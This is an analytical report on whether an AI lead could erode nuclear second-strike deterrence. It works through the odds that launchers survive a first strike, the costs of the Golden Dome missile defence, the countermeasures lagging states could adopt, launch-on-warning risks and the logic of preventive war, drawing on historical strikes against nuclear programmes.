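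### Why 99 percent may not be enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker destroys each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p multiplied by itself 100 times:

p^100

If p is 0.99, the chance that no launcher survives is about 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column of the table shows the chance that no more than two survive.

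| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Even destroying 99 percent of the launchers is hard, because the attacker has to find each one, identify it, track it, hit it and have the warhead work. If those five steps fail independently, each must succeed 99.8 percent of the time. Missile defence reduces the share of launchers the attacker has to destroy. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the attacker can intercept nine in ten of those warheads, destroying 99 percent of the launchers gives the same 90 percent chance of avoiding a retaliatory hit as destroying 99.9 percent without any defence.

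A small arsenal is much easier to eliminate in a first strike. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of five launchers has a 95 percent chance of destroying all five. Britain normally keeps just one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker that destroyed the rest in port would have to find only that one.

The weakest assumption here is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. The attacker would use the same satellites and software against every launcher, so its failures would tend to happen together. If there were a 90 percent chance that everything worked and no launcher survived, and a 10 percent chance that the rival had found a way to save ten of its 100 launchers, each launcher would still have a 99 percent chance of destruction on average. The chance of destroying them all would rise from 37 percent to 90, but the chance that ten or more survived would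 also rise, from less than one in ten million to one in ten.

The same clustering can ruin a plan that seems reliable. If tests of individual parts suggest a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is also a 20 percent chance of a flaw that affects the whole system, the chance of destroying every launcher falls from 90 percent to about 72 percent. The target's behaviour can also link the failures, because if the first explosions come a few minutes early, they warn every surviving crew of the attack.

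An attacker can't rehearse a whole disarming strike to discover such flaws, though it can test some of the parts. It could track its own submarines and check whether its software correctly predicts when the rival's boats will return to port. But it can't try its malware on the real command network without risking discovery, and it can't find out beforehand whether every weapon would arrive at the right moment or how the rival's officers would behave. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo would give the president good reason to be skeptical.

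The testing problem is worse because showing that a method is highly reliable takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a method fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. China has six missile submarines, which gives an attacker few real targets to test against. A superintelligence could run billions of simulated attacks, but if the simulation got the rival's decoys wrong, more runs would not correct the error.

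### Where Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, while Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could end it. All three accept that a state might be vulnerable for a while if its rival's sensors improved faster than it could adapt. Pimpale also says that no country can now find all of another's submarines, and that his argument doesn't show that submarines will inevitably become detectable.

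Their main factual disagreement is about who would adapt faster. Winter-Levy points out that the target doesn't need the best AI to protect itself, since it can hang nets, build decoys and drive its launchers faster. Pimpale replies that the attacker would keep countering those measures because it does research faster. He assumes only that by the mid-2030s there will be AI colleagues that can do most programming and office work, which is less than superintelligence.

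For the next few years, the timing supports Winter-Levy's argument. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build the necessary systems, but America's lead over China is about half a year. China would see the satellites and interceptors being deployed and could cover its roads within months. Only a much larger lead, or AI progress so fast that half a year was worth decades, would reverse this.

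The exception is an improvement that a rival can't see. Winter-Levy himself raises the possibility that a state could suddenly get much better at analysing data it already collects, with no new satellite or drone to warn its rival. Pimpale suggests that the leader could hide military sensors inside ordinary-looking satellite networks, though he doubts it could keep them secret for long. A rival that didn't know its launchers were visible would have no reason to hide them better. This is the most worrying version of the argument, and AI companies are already good at the kind of software it requires.

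Whether a disarming strike is worth the risk may also depend on the target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that a strike on China would probably never be certain enough to justify the risk, since China has its own AI industry and could use any delay to strengthen its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but very little AI, so delay would help it less. The essay expects smaller nuclear powers to be much easier to disarm. The survival arithmetic supports this, at least for states with few launchers.

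The other disagreement is about how much risk a leader would accept, and better sensors would not resolve it. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of success is 37 percent if any survivor counts as failure, but 92 percent if it can accept up to two. Winter-Levy stresses that one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, enough to make victory meaningless. A Chinese submarine carries only 12 missiles, but those could still destroy several cities. Pimpale allows that some leaders might accept the loss of a city or two, especially if they were already at war or ruled an authoritarian state. He also expects missile defence to stop most of the surviving weapons.

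Governments have spent a lot of money to make a nuclear first strike less of a gamble. An ISSF policy roundtable, from a forum for security scholars, cites historical research showing that the United States never fully accepted that it had to remain vulnerable to Soviet retaliation, and tried hard to escape that vulnerability. A government may make such preparations only to limit the damage if deterrence fails, which is very different from planning to start a war, but a rival watching them can't easily tell which purpose they serve.

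### Whether a threat would be enough

A leading state might get what it wanted just by threatening a strike, which is the bargaining power Pimpale has in mind. For example, a country that expected to lose its nuclear weapons in the first hour of a war might well give up a disputed island.

The threat can work without perfect technology if the other side has enough doubt. But the leader can't be certain either. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. A leader with a 90 percent chance of a clean strike has a 10 percent chance of losing at least one city, possibly for the sake of that island. The rival can guess that the leader is reluctant to run this risk, and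 refuse to give in.

The Cold War offers examples on both sides. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not. In 1962, when its nuclear forces were much weaker than America's, it withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so American nuclear superiority was at most part of the reason for the Soviet withdrawal.

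A threat, unlike a surprise attack, also requires the leader to convince its rival that the rival's weapons are vulnerable. The most convincing proof is to reveal something about where they are, but the rival can then move them and work out how the leader found them. Pimpale accepts that an open build-up gives the target time to prepare, but thinks the leader's faster research could keep it ahead anyway. If he's wrong, each demand would make the next one less believable.

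The LessWrong essay describes a slower method, in which the leader makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. It might build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, quietly damage China's industry with deniable cyberattacks, and persuade Chinese officials that they would lose a war. The leader wouldn't need to find any submarines, but it would have to judge correctly how much China would tolerate. The essay concedes that this is very hard to predict, because a government may endure serious harm without escalating and then react violently to a minor provocation.

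## Missile defence and the lagging state's countermeasures

A missile that survives a first strike still has to reach its target. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and the defender has different chances to stop it along the way.

A missile's boost phase, when its engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. The rocket is large, fragile and still carrying its warheads, and it is so hot that satellites can see it easily. But an interceptor must be close to reach it in time. Ships and bases outside China or Russia are too far from missiles launched deep inland, so planners want to keep interceptors in orbit.

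In mid-course, the warhead coasts through space for about 20 minutes. That gives a defender more time, and a few ground sites can cover a whole continent. The United States has 44 mid-course interceptors in Alaska and California, and interceptors of this type have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. The main problem is decoys. There is no air to slow a foil balloon, so it travels as fast as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms, and the attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. If each missile released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, a defender firing once at each object would use 180 interceptors against 18 missiles.

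AI could help missile defences tell decoys from warheads, because a light balloon decoy cools and wobbles differently from a warhead. But the software would need data on the rival's decoys, and the rival could keep its best ones hidden until a war.

On the final approach, which lasts about a minute, the air slows or burns up the light decoys. But the warhead is travelling at several kilometres a second, and each interceptor battery can protect only a small area, so defending a whole country this way would take batteries around every city.

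### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

An interceptor orbiting low enough to reach a rising rocket can't stay above one spot. It circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, mostly over oceans and other countries. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) calculates that the United States would need 20 interceptors within reach to take two shots at each of ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Keeping 20 within reach at all times would take 7,800 in orbit, so only one in 390 would be within reach at any moment.

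That works out at 780 interceptors per missile. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, told Responsible Statecraft that the figure could be as high as 1,000. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives more than 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The number depends on the speed of the interceptors, the latitudes they have to cover and how quickly commanders can fire.

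Losing one minute can more than double the number of interceptors a defender needs. Suppose a rocket burns for four minutes and the defender needs one minute to detect it and decide to fire. The interceptor then has three minutes to reach the rocket before it burns out. If the rival builds a rocket that burns for only three minutes, the interceptor has two, and its reach shrinks by a third. The area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach, so the defender needs 2.25 times as many interceptors.

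The problem is worst when all the missiles are launched together from a small area. If they were launched an hour apart, other satellites would pass overhead between launches, and the same constellation could stop many more missiles. A rival would therefore try to launch all its missiles at once. It could also shoot down the few satellites overhead just before launching, though others would arrive within minutes.

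### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The first stage of the programme, now called Golden Dome, is much more limited. General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who heads the programme, said in September 2026 that this stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on America's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A stage due by 2035 would add lasers, new sensors and other technology that isn't ready yet.

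Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that met Trump's original order. The two figures describe different systems over different periods, so both could be right. According to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein complained that outside analysts take the cost of an old system and multiply it. But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design, so CBO has little choice but to guess what the system will include.

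The orbiting interceptors would account for $743 billion of CBO's total. Each would cost $22 million and last only about five years, because thin air drags it down. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's conclusion that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, noted to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors. His criticism applies more to the price than to the conclusion about Russia and China, since any satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of a given launch site.

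Guetlein told Congress in April that the orbiting interceptors might be too expensive to include in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The Space Force is still funding a contest to develop them, with up to $3.2 billion for 12 companies. In August Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests of software, propulsion and other parts. But in late November the Pentagon dropped five of them from parts of the contest because they had not performed well enough, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build the hardware.

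Golden Dome's flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for the programme by April, and Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the extra money was unlikely to arrive. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* calls funding the biggest risk to the timetable.

China appears to have tested an orbiting interceptor first. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that in late October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times). Reuters couldn't establish whether it hit. The Pentagon has confirmed that China tested a weapon in space, but not that the target was a missile. Two of the sources said American officials also see the weapon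 as a threat to satellites, which would make it useful against Golden Dome even if it never stopped a missile.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Even if a missile shield works, a rival can respond by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends on missiles, and eventually runs out of money. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents for each dollar the rival spends.

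Those figures assume that every interceptor can reach the missile. For interceptors in orbit, the cost of stopping one more missile launched with the others is

(number in orbit for each one within reach) × (shots per missile) × (price of an interceptor)

If one interceptor in 20 is within reach and one shot is enough, the defender needs 20 interceptors at $100,000 each, or $2 million, for every $1 million missile, so the attacker again spends less than the defender. The last row of the table uses CBO's ratio, which is much worse for the defender.

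| Interceptors within reach | Shots per missile | Price of an interceptor | Cost to stop a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| All | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 390 | 2 | $100,000 | $78 million |

Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing America's 400 silo-based missiles, along with their silos and command centres, would cost about $141 billion, or some $350 million for each deployed missile. But CBO's orbiting interceptors would cost about $74 billion over 20 years for each missile they could engage at once, roughly 200 times as much. If AI cut the cost of the interceptors by 90% but didn't change the cost of the missiles, the interceptors would still cost about 20 times as much.

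Cheaper interceptors are one of several things that could give the advantage back to the defender. In the example with one interceptor in 20 within reach, a price below $50,000 each would be enough. That may be impossible for interceptors in orbit, however clever the design. At CBO's assumed launch price of $500 a kilogram, which is lower than typical prices today, launching a 100-kilogram interceptor would cost $50,000, leaving nothing to build it with. AI is more likely to produce a $100,000 ground-based interceptor, which would have to deal with decoys.

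Faster interceptors would help more. If they could reach twice as far, each would cover about four times the area, so one in five interceptors would be within reach of a missile instead of one in 20. If the faster interceptors cost the same, the cost of stopping a missile would fall from $2 million to $500,000. Lasers could have a similar effect if they could fire repeatedly from a great distance, and better software could shorten the minute it takes to detect a missile and decide how to respond.

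A successful first strike would change the cost comparison most. If the leader could destroy 95 percent of the lagging state's missiles on the ground, the lagging state would have to buy 20, for $20 million, to have one survive on average. If the leader's attacking missiles also cost only $100,000 each and it fired two at each target, it would spend $4 million on the attack and $2 million on intercepting the survivor. At CBO's ratio, however, intercepting the survivor would cost $78 million, and the lagging state would again spend less than the leader. In practice, the leader might spend less than that on interception, because the survivors of a surprise attack would probably launch at different times.

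None of this guarantees that an interceptor will hit. Even if firing two interceptors at each missile gives a 96 percent chance of stopping it, the chance of stopping all ten missiles in an attack is only about 66 percent.

### What a lagging state could build

A state that doubts its deterrent has many ways to strengthen it. The table gives rough estimates based on past programmes, so a rich state in a hurry could beat some of the times.

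| Measure | Cost | Time | Effect on the risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads on existing missiles | Low if it has spare warheads | Months to a few years | Some increase |
| More silos and missiles | High | 2 to 5 years | Small increase |
| Moving launchers out of their bases | Low | Hours to days | Increase during a crisis |
| More submarines | Very high | 5 years or more | Little change, or a decrease |
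| Decoys | Low | 1 to 5 years | Little change |
| Weapons that avoid missile defences | High | Often over 10 years | Some increase |
| Hardened command | Moderate to high | Several years | Decrease |
| Launch on warning | Low with sensors in place, otherwise billions of dollars | Days, or about a decade from nothing | Large increase |
| Automated retaliation | Fairly low | A few years | Potentially the largest increase |

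Putting more warheads on existing missiles is the quickest way to enlarge an arsenal, but it also makes each missile a better target, because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy a missile carrying six. A government that knows this may feel pressure to fire such missiles before it loses them.

If the lagging state builds more silos, an attacker needs more warheads. Pimpale warns that the lagging state could pay more for each silo than the leader pays to defeat it. That may be true of a silo with a missile inside, but an empty one costs less, and the attacker still can't safely ignore it.

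Missile trucks can leave their garrisons within hours, but the rival may see this as preparation for an attack. Submarines cost much more, with America's Columbia class averaging over $10 billion a boat, but a government that trusts its submarines doesn't have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

Decoys are cheap and do little to make anyone fire sooner, although they use up weight that could have gone to another warhead.

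Hardened command means deep bunkers, flying command posts and spare radio transmitters that would still work after an attack. These can take years to build and need constant upkeep. Like submarines, they make accidental war less likely, because leaders who expect to be able to order a launch later have less reason to order one now.

### What Russia and China have built

Russia has gone furthest in developing weapons designed to evade missile defences. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several of them as Russia's answer to America's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at the edge of space; Burevestnik, a low-flying nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant for coastal targets.

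Avangard entered service in December 2019. It is launched on an ordinary rocket, so an interceptor could still stop it by hitting the rocket during its boost phase. Burevestnik and Poseidon never enter space, so Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors could not stop them. Both have been slow to develop, and Russia was still testing them in October 2025, when it claimed that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. An explosion in 2019, which American officials linked to Burevestnik, killed at least five Russian specialists. Sarmat, a heavy missile that Putin presented in the same speech, destroyed its test silo in September 2024.

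China has relied more on numbers. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile of about 600 warheads to pass 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 outside analysts used commercial satellite images to find three new fields with about 320 silos. China had probably finished building the silos by the end of 2022, and in December 2025 the Pentagon said China had likely loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. That is already ten times as many missiles as CBO's constellation could engage at once. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the 320 silos would need 640, over a third of the warheads the United States had deployed in 2025.

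Neither build-up began as a response to advanced AI. Putin gave his speech more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, and China was digging silos by 2021. Both build-ups also began before Golden Dome. Russia said it was responding to missile defence, and the weapons it chose fit that explanation. China says much less about its reasons. It has long objected to American missile defences, but it also worries about accurate conventional weapons and a possible war over Taiwan, and it may simply want an arsenal closer to those of the United States and Russia.

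There appears to be no public evidence that either state has enlarged its arsenal out of fear of American AI. The two governments called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025, but it is hard to tell which of their later decisions it caused, since work on most of these weapons was already under way. The build-ups do show how quickly a state can respond to a threat it takes seriously. China built hundreds of silos in about the minimum time that Pimpale thinks a leading state would need to build a system for finding submarines.

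### Launch on warning and automated retaliation

A state can also protect its missiles by firing them before the attacking warheads land. This option, called launch on warning, costs little for a state that already has the satellites and radars to detect an attack. The United States and Russia have kept the option for decades, and China is moving towards it. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China's infrared satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and that an alert could reach a command centre within three to four minutes.

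Against an intercontinental missile, this leaves over 25 minutes to check the alarm, reach the leader and pass on an order. But Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The same alert would leave only six or seven minutes for those steps.

Warning systems have failed before. In November 1979 a training program at the American air defence command produced false signs of a huge Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

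Nobody knows the yearly chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, but even a small chance adds up over decades. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such launch in 30 years is about 26 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 3 percent. AI could lower the risk by checking one sensor against another, but it could also help a rival fool the sensors.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that states that believe a disarming strike is possible may be quick to fire in a crisis, even if they are wrong. A lagging government could therefore adopt launch on warning years before the leader had any of the weapons it feared.

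They also think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as a precedent. An enemy gains little by killing a state's leaders if a machine can give the launch order in their place. Such a system is also fairly cheap. The Soviet Union had Perimeter in service by the mid-1980s and adapted an existing missile to broadcast the order.

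The danger of an automated retaliation system depends on what triggers it. A system that waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil is much harder to fool than one that acts on satellite warnings, because sunlight can cause a false satellite warning but can't produce the seismic signals of a series of blasts. If the system acts on warnings alone, nobody can question an implausible one, such as a warning of an attack with only five missiles. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is less clear whether every nuclear power would follow that principle.

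### Whether countermeasures only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that all such measures only delay defeat unless the lagging state also improves its own AI. Making the leader unsure of success gives the lagging state time to develop better AI and better hiding places, which make the leader unsure again. A state without an AI industry can't make much use of that time, and the leader's technology and economy eventually overwhelm it.

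The economic part of this argument is stronger than it looks, because the leader can afford a ratio of 78 to 1 once its economy is 78 times larger than the rival's. If robots doubled one economy every year while an equal one stood still, the gap would reach that size in between six and seven years. America's economy is already about 15 times larger than Russia's, so at the same growth rate it would take less than two and a half years. The leader would still have to turn that wealth into satellites, and the rival would see it launching them.

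Spending on a missile shield would buy protection only against ballistic missiles. The essay itself lists torpedoes, stealth bombers and smuggled bombs as ways around a shield. The leader would need a separate defence against each. Fearon argues that simple countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, but a lagging state might need good AI to learn which of its hiding places no longer worked.

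The essay also cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of competing with a richer rival. Nobody disarmed it, and Russia inherited its weapons and still uses them to deter the United States. The Soviet case shows that nuclear weapons can't save a government from economic decline or its own people, but it is poor evidence that decline makes the weapons useless.

China has an AI industry that can use the delay. Russia and North Korea would have to rely on China to share its models and chips. Even so, the essay's prediction for them depends on the leader's economy growing explosively for years. If growth slows sooner, a few years of delay from their deterrents may be enough.

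## When a lagging state has reason to strike first

A lagging government that expects to lose its deterrent could attack while it still has one. Strategists call this preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Pre-emption, by contrast, responds to an attack that a government believes is imminent. A lagging state might seize an island before the leading state's new weapons arrive, bomb the leading state's data centres, or start a wider war in the hope of ending the race.

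War is so destructive that two sensible governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason they may not. Suppose the leading state promises never to use its future strength to demand more. It may be sincere, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The lagging state knows this, so it has little reason to trust the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

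This can happen even if neither side is misinformed or unusually greedy, and even if the declining state doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon thinks such a state fears the peace it will have to accept later. China could be sure that American troops would never land in Shanghai and still fear having to take American terms on Taiwan and trade.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state builds it. The risk depends on the size and speed of the shift in power, and on the losses a war would cause.

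### The strike-or-wait calculation

Let everything in dispute be worth 1. If the laggard has a chance p1 of winning a war today, and the war would cost it c, then fighting now is worth

p1 − c

If it waits, the most that the leader can give it in the meantime is the whole stake. Once the balance has shifted, the leader will offer only what the laggard could get by fighting at that point, when its chance of winning is p2. With d as the weight the laggard puts on the future, waiting is worth at most

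(1 − d) + d × (p2 − c)

The last bracket can't fall below zero, because the lagging state can always give in instead of fighting a hopeless war. The table uses p1 = 0.5 and d = 0.9.

| Case | Later chance of winning (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Fight |
| Small fall | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | Wait |
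| Sudden fall, very costly war | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Wait |

After a small fall, waiting is only slightly better for the laggard than fighting, and only if the leader immediately gives up at least three-quarters of the stake. If the leader offered half, waiting would be worth 0.275 and the laggard would do better to fight. An American president seems very unlikely to concede three-quarters of a stake to China because American AI was improving.

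Nuclear retaliation could plausibly raise the cost of war to 0.6. In this example, the lagging state would rather give up everything in dispute than fight whenever the cost is above 0.4. But this assumes that its government could survive the loss. A dictator who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, whether or not he fights has less reason to avoid war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift must be before no deal can prevent war. If war would destroy a share w of the stake, and both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state's chance of winning must fall by more than

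w / (1 − w)

If a war would destroy 20 percent of the stake, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, a shift that can't happen. Smaller shifts can still cause a war if the stronger side drives a hard bargain, as the leader does in the example above.

A big advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful deal can last if a state's chance of winning is higher when it strikes first than when it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war would cost each side 20% of the value of what they are fighting over, the gap has to exceed 40 percentage points. Weapons that could destroy an arsenal on the ground might create such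 a gap. But he doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself, since Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first gave an advantage, yet had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

Powell describes another motive for war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. If a state must keep spending heavily to deter an attack, it may eventually prefer a war that could remove the threat for good. A lagging state trying to keep up with a much richer leader would be in that position, although the Soviet Union was in the same position in the 1980s and didn't attack.

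### Gradual and abrupt progress

In OpenAI's paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI by imagining two nations. The leader can keep racing or agree to preserve rough parity. The laggard, which is permanently behind, can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the laggard would lose by attacking and could accept the results of waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, the laggard may expect waiting to harm it more than attacking would.

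The calculation supports them. If the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps instead of all at once, fighting is never better for it than the best outcome it could get by waiting, even though it ends up just as weak. But the leader has to keep making large concessions, starting with 75 percent of the stake and then 70 percent. Gradual progress makes a peaceful deal possible, but it doesn't make the leader any more willing to offer those concessions.

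Gradual progress in AI could still have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a change to an army's supply routes that might look attractive for the first five moves and prove disastrous at the sixth. Only a planner that can see at least six moves ahead would avoid the trap. A small improvement in planning could therefore let one side set traps that the other can't escape.

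A lagging state may also have less reason to strike first, because turning a sudden jump in AI into missiles and submarines takes years. A government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack. It would have much less time if the jump were in hacking ability.

### Attacking on a guess

In practice, a lagging state would have to guess what was coming, partly from evidence that the leader was trying to hide. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can threaten to stop by force. If the rival can see the investment clearly, the threat is enough to prevent it without a war. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

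Such attacks can hit a state that isn't arming. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear weapons programme, but inspectors later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein couldn't easily prove that he had no secret weapons, and he also wanted Iran to think he might have some.

Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the model inside it can do. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could make important discoveries in a data centre while leaving outsiders very little to observe. If so, China might see the building go up and never know whether the system inside had found a better way to track Chinese submarines. Kreps and colleagues ask whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

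A lagging state can have reason to attack even if it isn't sure that its power will suddenly fall. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning a war will either drop to 0.05 or stay at 0.5. If the cost of war is 0.2, fighting becomes the better choice once the state thinks the drop is about 26 percent likely. If the cost is 0.3, the threshold rises to about 44 percent. *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, which adds a bond market to the standard model, finds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Superintelligence looks roughly like such a shift to a government that doubts it will arrive soon but fears what it could do.

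### The record with nuclear programmes

A rival's first nuclear weapon is the closest historical parallel to the sudden shift that a state lagging in AI might fear. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before and after its first nuclear test in August 1949. In May of that year, a committee of senior officers reported that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It also concluded that the bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Red Army would still have been able to advance into western Europe. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week.

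The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 it sounded out Moscow about cooperating, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that an attack would probably delay China by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance much.

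Other governments did attack. The delays in the table are estimates, and most are disputed.

| Attack | Immediate result | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor | Disputed; possibly none | No immediate attack on Israel |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | A computer worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Months, or up to two years | Hacking of American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco |
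| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Bombing badly damaged the main enrichment sites, and Israel killed over a dozen scientists | Months in an early American estimate; one to two years in a later one | About 550 missiles at Israel, and an attack on an American base in Qatar |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | A much longer bombing campaign | Too early to judge | Thousands of missiles and drones, and control of the Strait of Hormuz |

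Osirak is the most disputed case. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After Israel bombed it, Iraq put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors learned the extent of that effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. The bombing probably made a reactor-based bomb impossible for a while, but it also drove the programme to places where Israel couldn't see it.

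Stuxnet, a computer worm that journalists traced to the United States and Israel, broke Iranian centrifuges without killing anyone or starting a war. The worm spread beyond its target, and security researchers identified it in 2010. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later installed thousands more.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025, they had overwhelming control of the air and the heaviest conventional bombs in the American arsenal. But inspectors still lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten nuclear bombs if enriched further. Eight months later the two countries went to war with Iran again and gave its nuclear programme as one of their reasons, so the delay from the first attack clearly hadn't satisfied them.

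Besides bombing nuclear programmes, states have targeted the scientists who work in them. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. Iran's experience suggests that a large programme can survive such losses, but a small one that depends on a few people might not.

### How often states choose to strike

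Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons, several of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. Horschig's *Replication Data for*, which covers such attacks from 1942 to 2023, reports an upward trend, though from a small set of cases. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and in no case did a rival bomb the programme before it succeeded.

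Iraq and Iran still had no known nuclear weapon after being attacked, but that doesn't show that bombing works. A lost war and years of inspections did more to stop Iraq than the raid on Osirak. Governments may also be more willing to bomb a programme that they expect to be able to stop.

Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained attackers less than one might expect. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. It found that neither possible military retaliation nor international condemnation explained these decisions. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. Past violent conflict between the two countries also made an attack more likely. Another team got the same result when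 it reran the study's data and code, which confirms the calculations but doesn't test the explanation on new cases.

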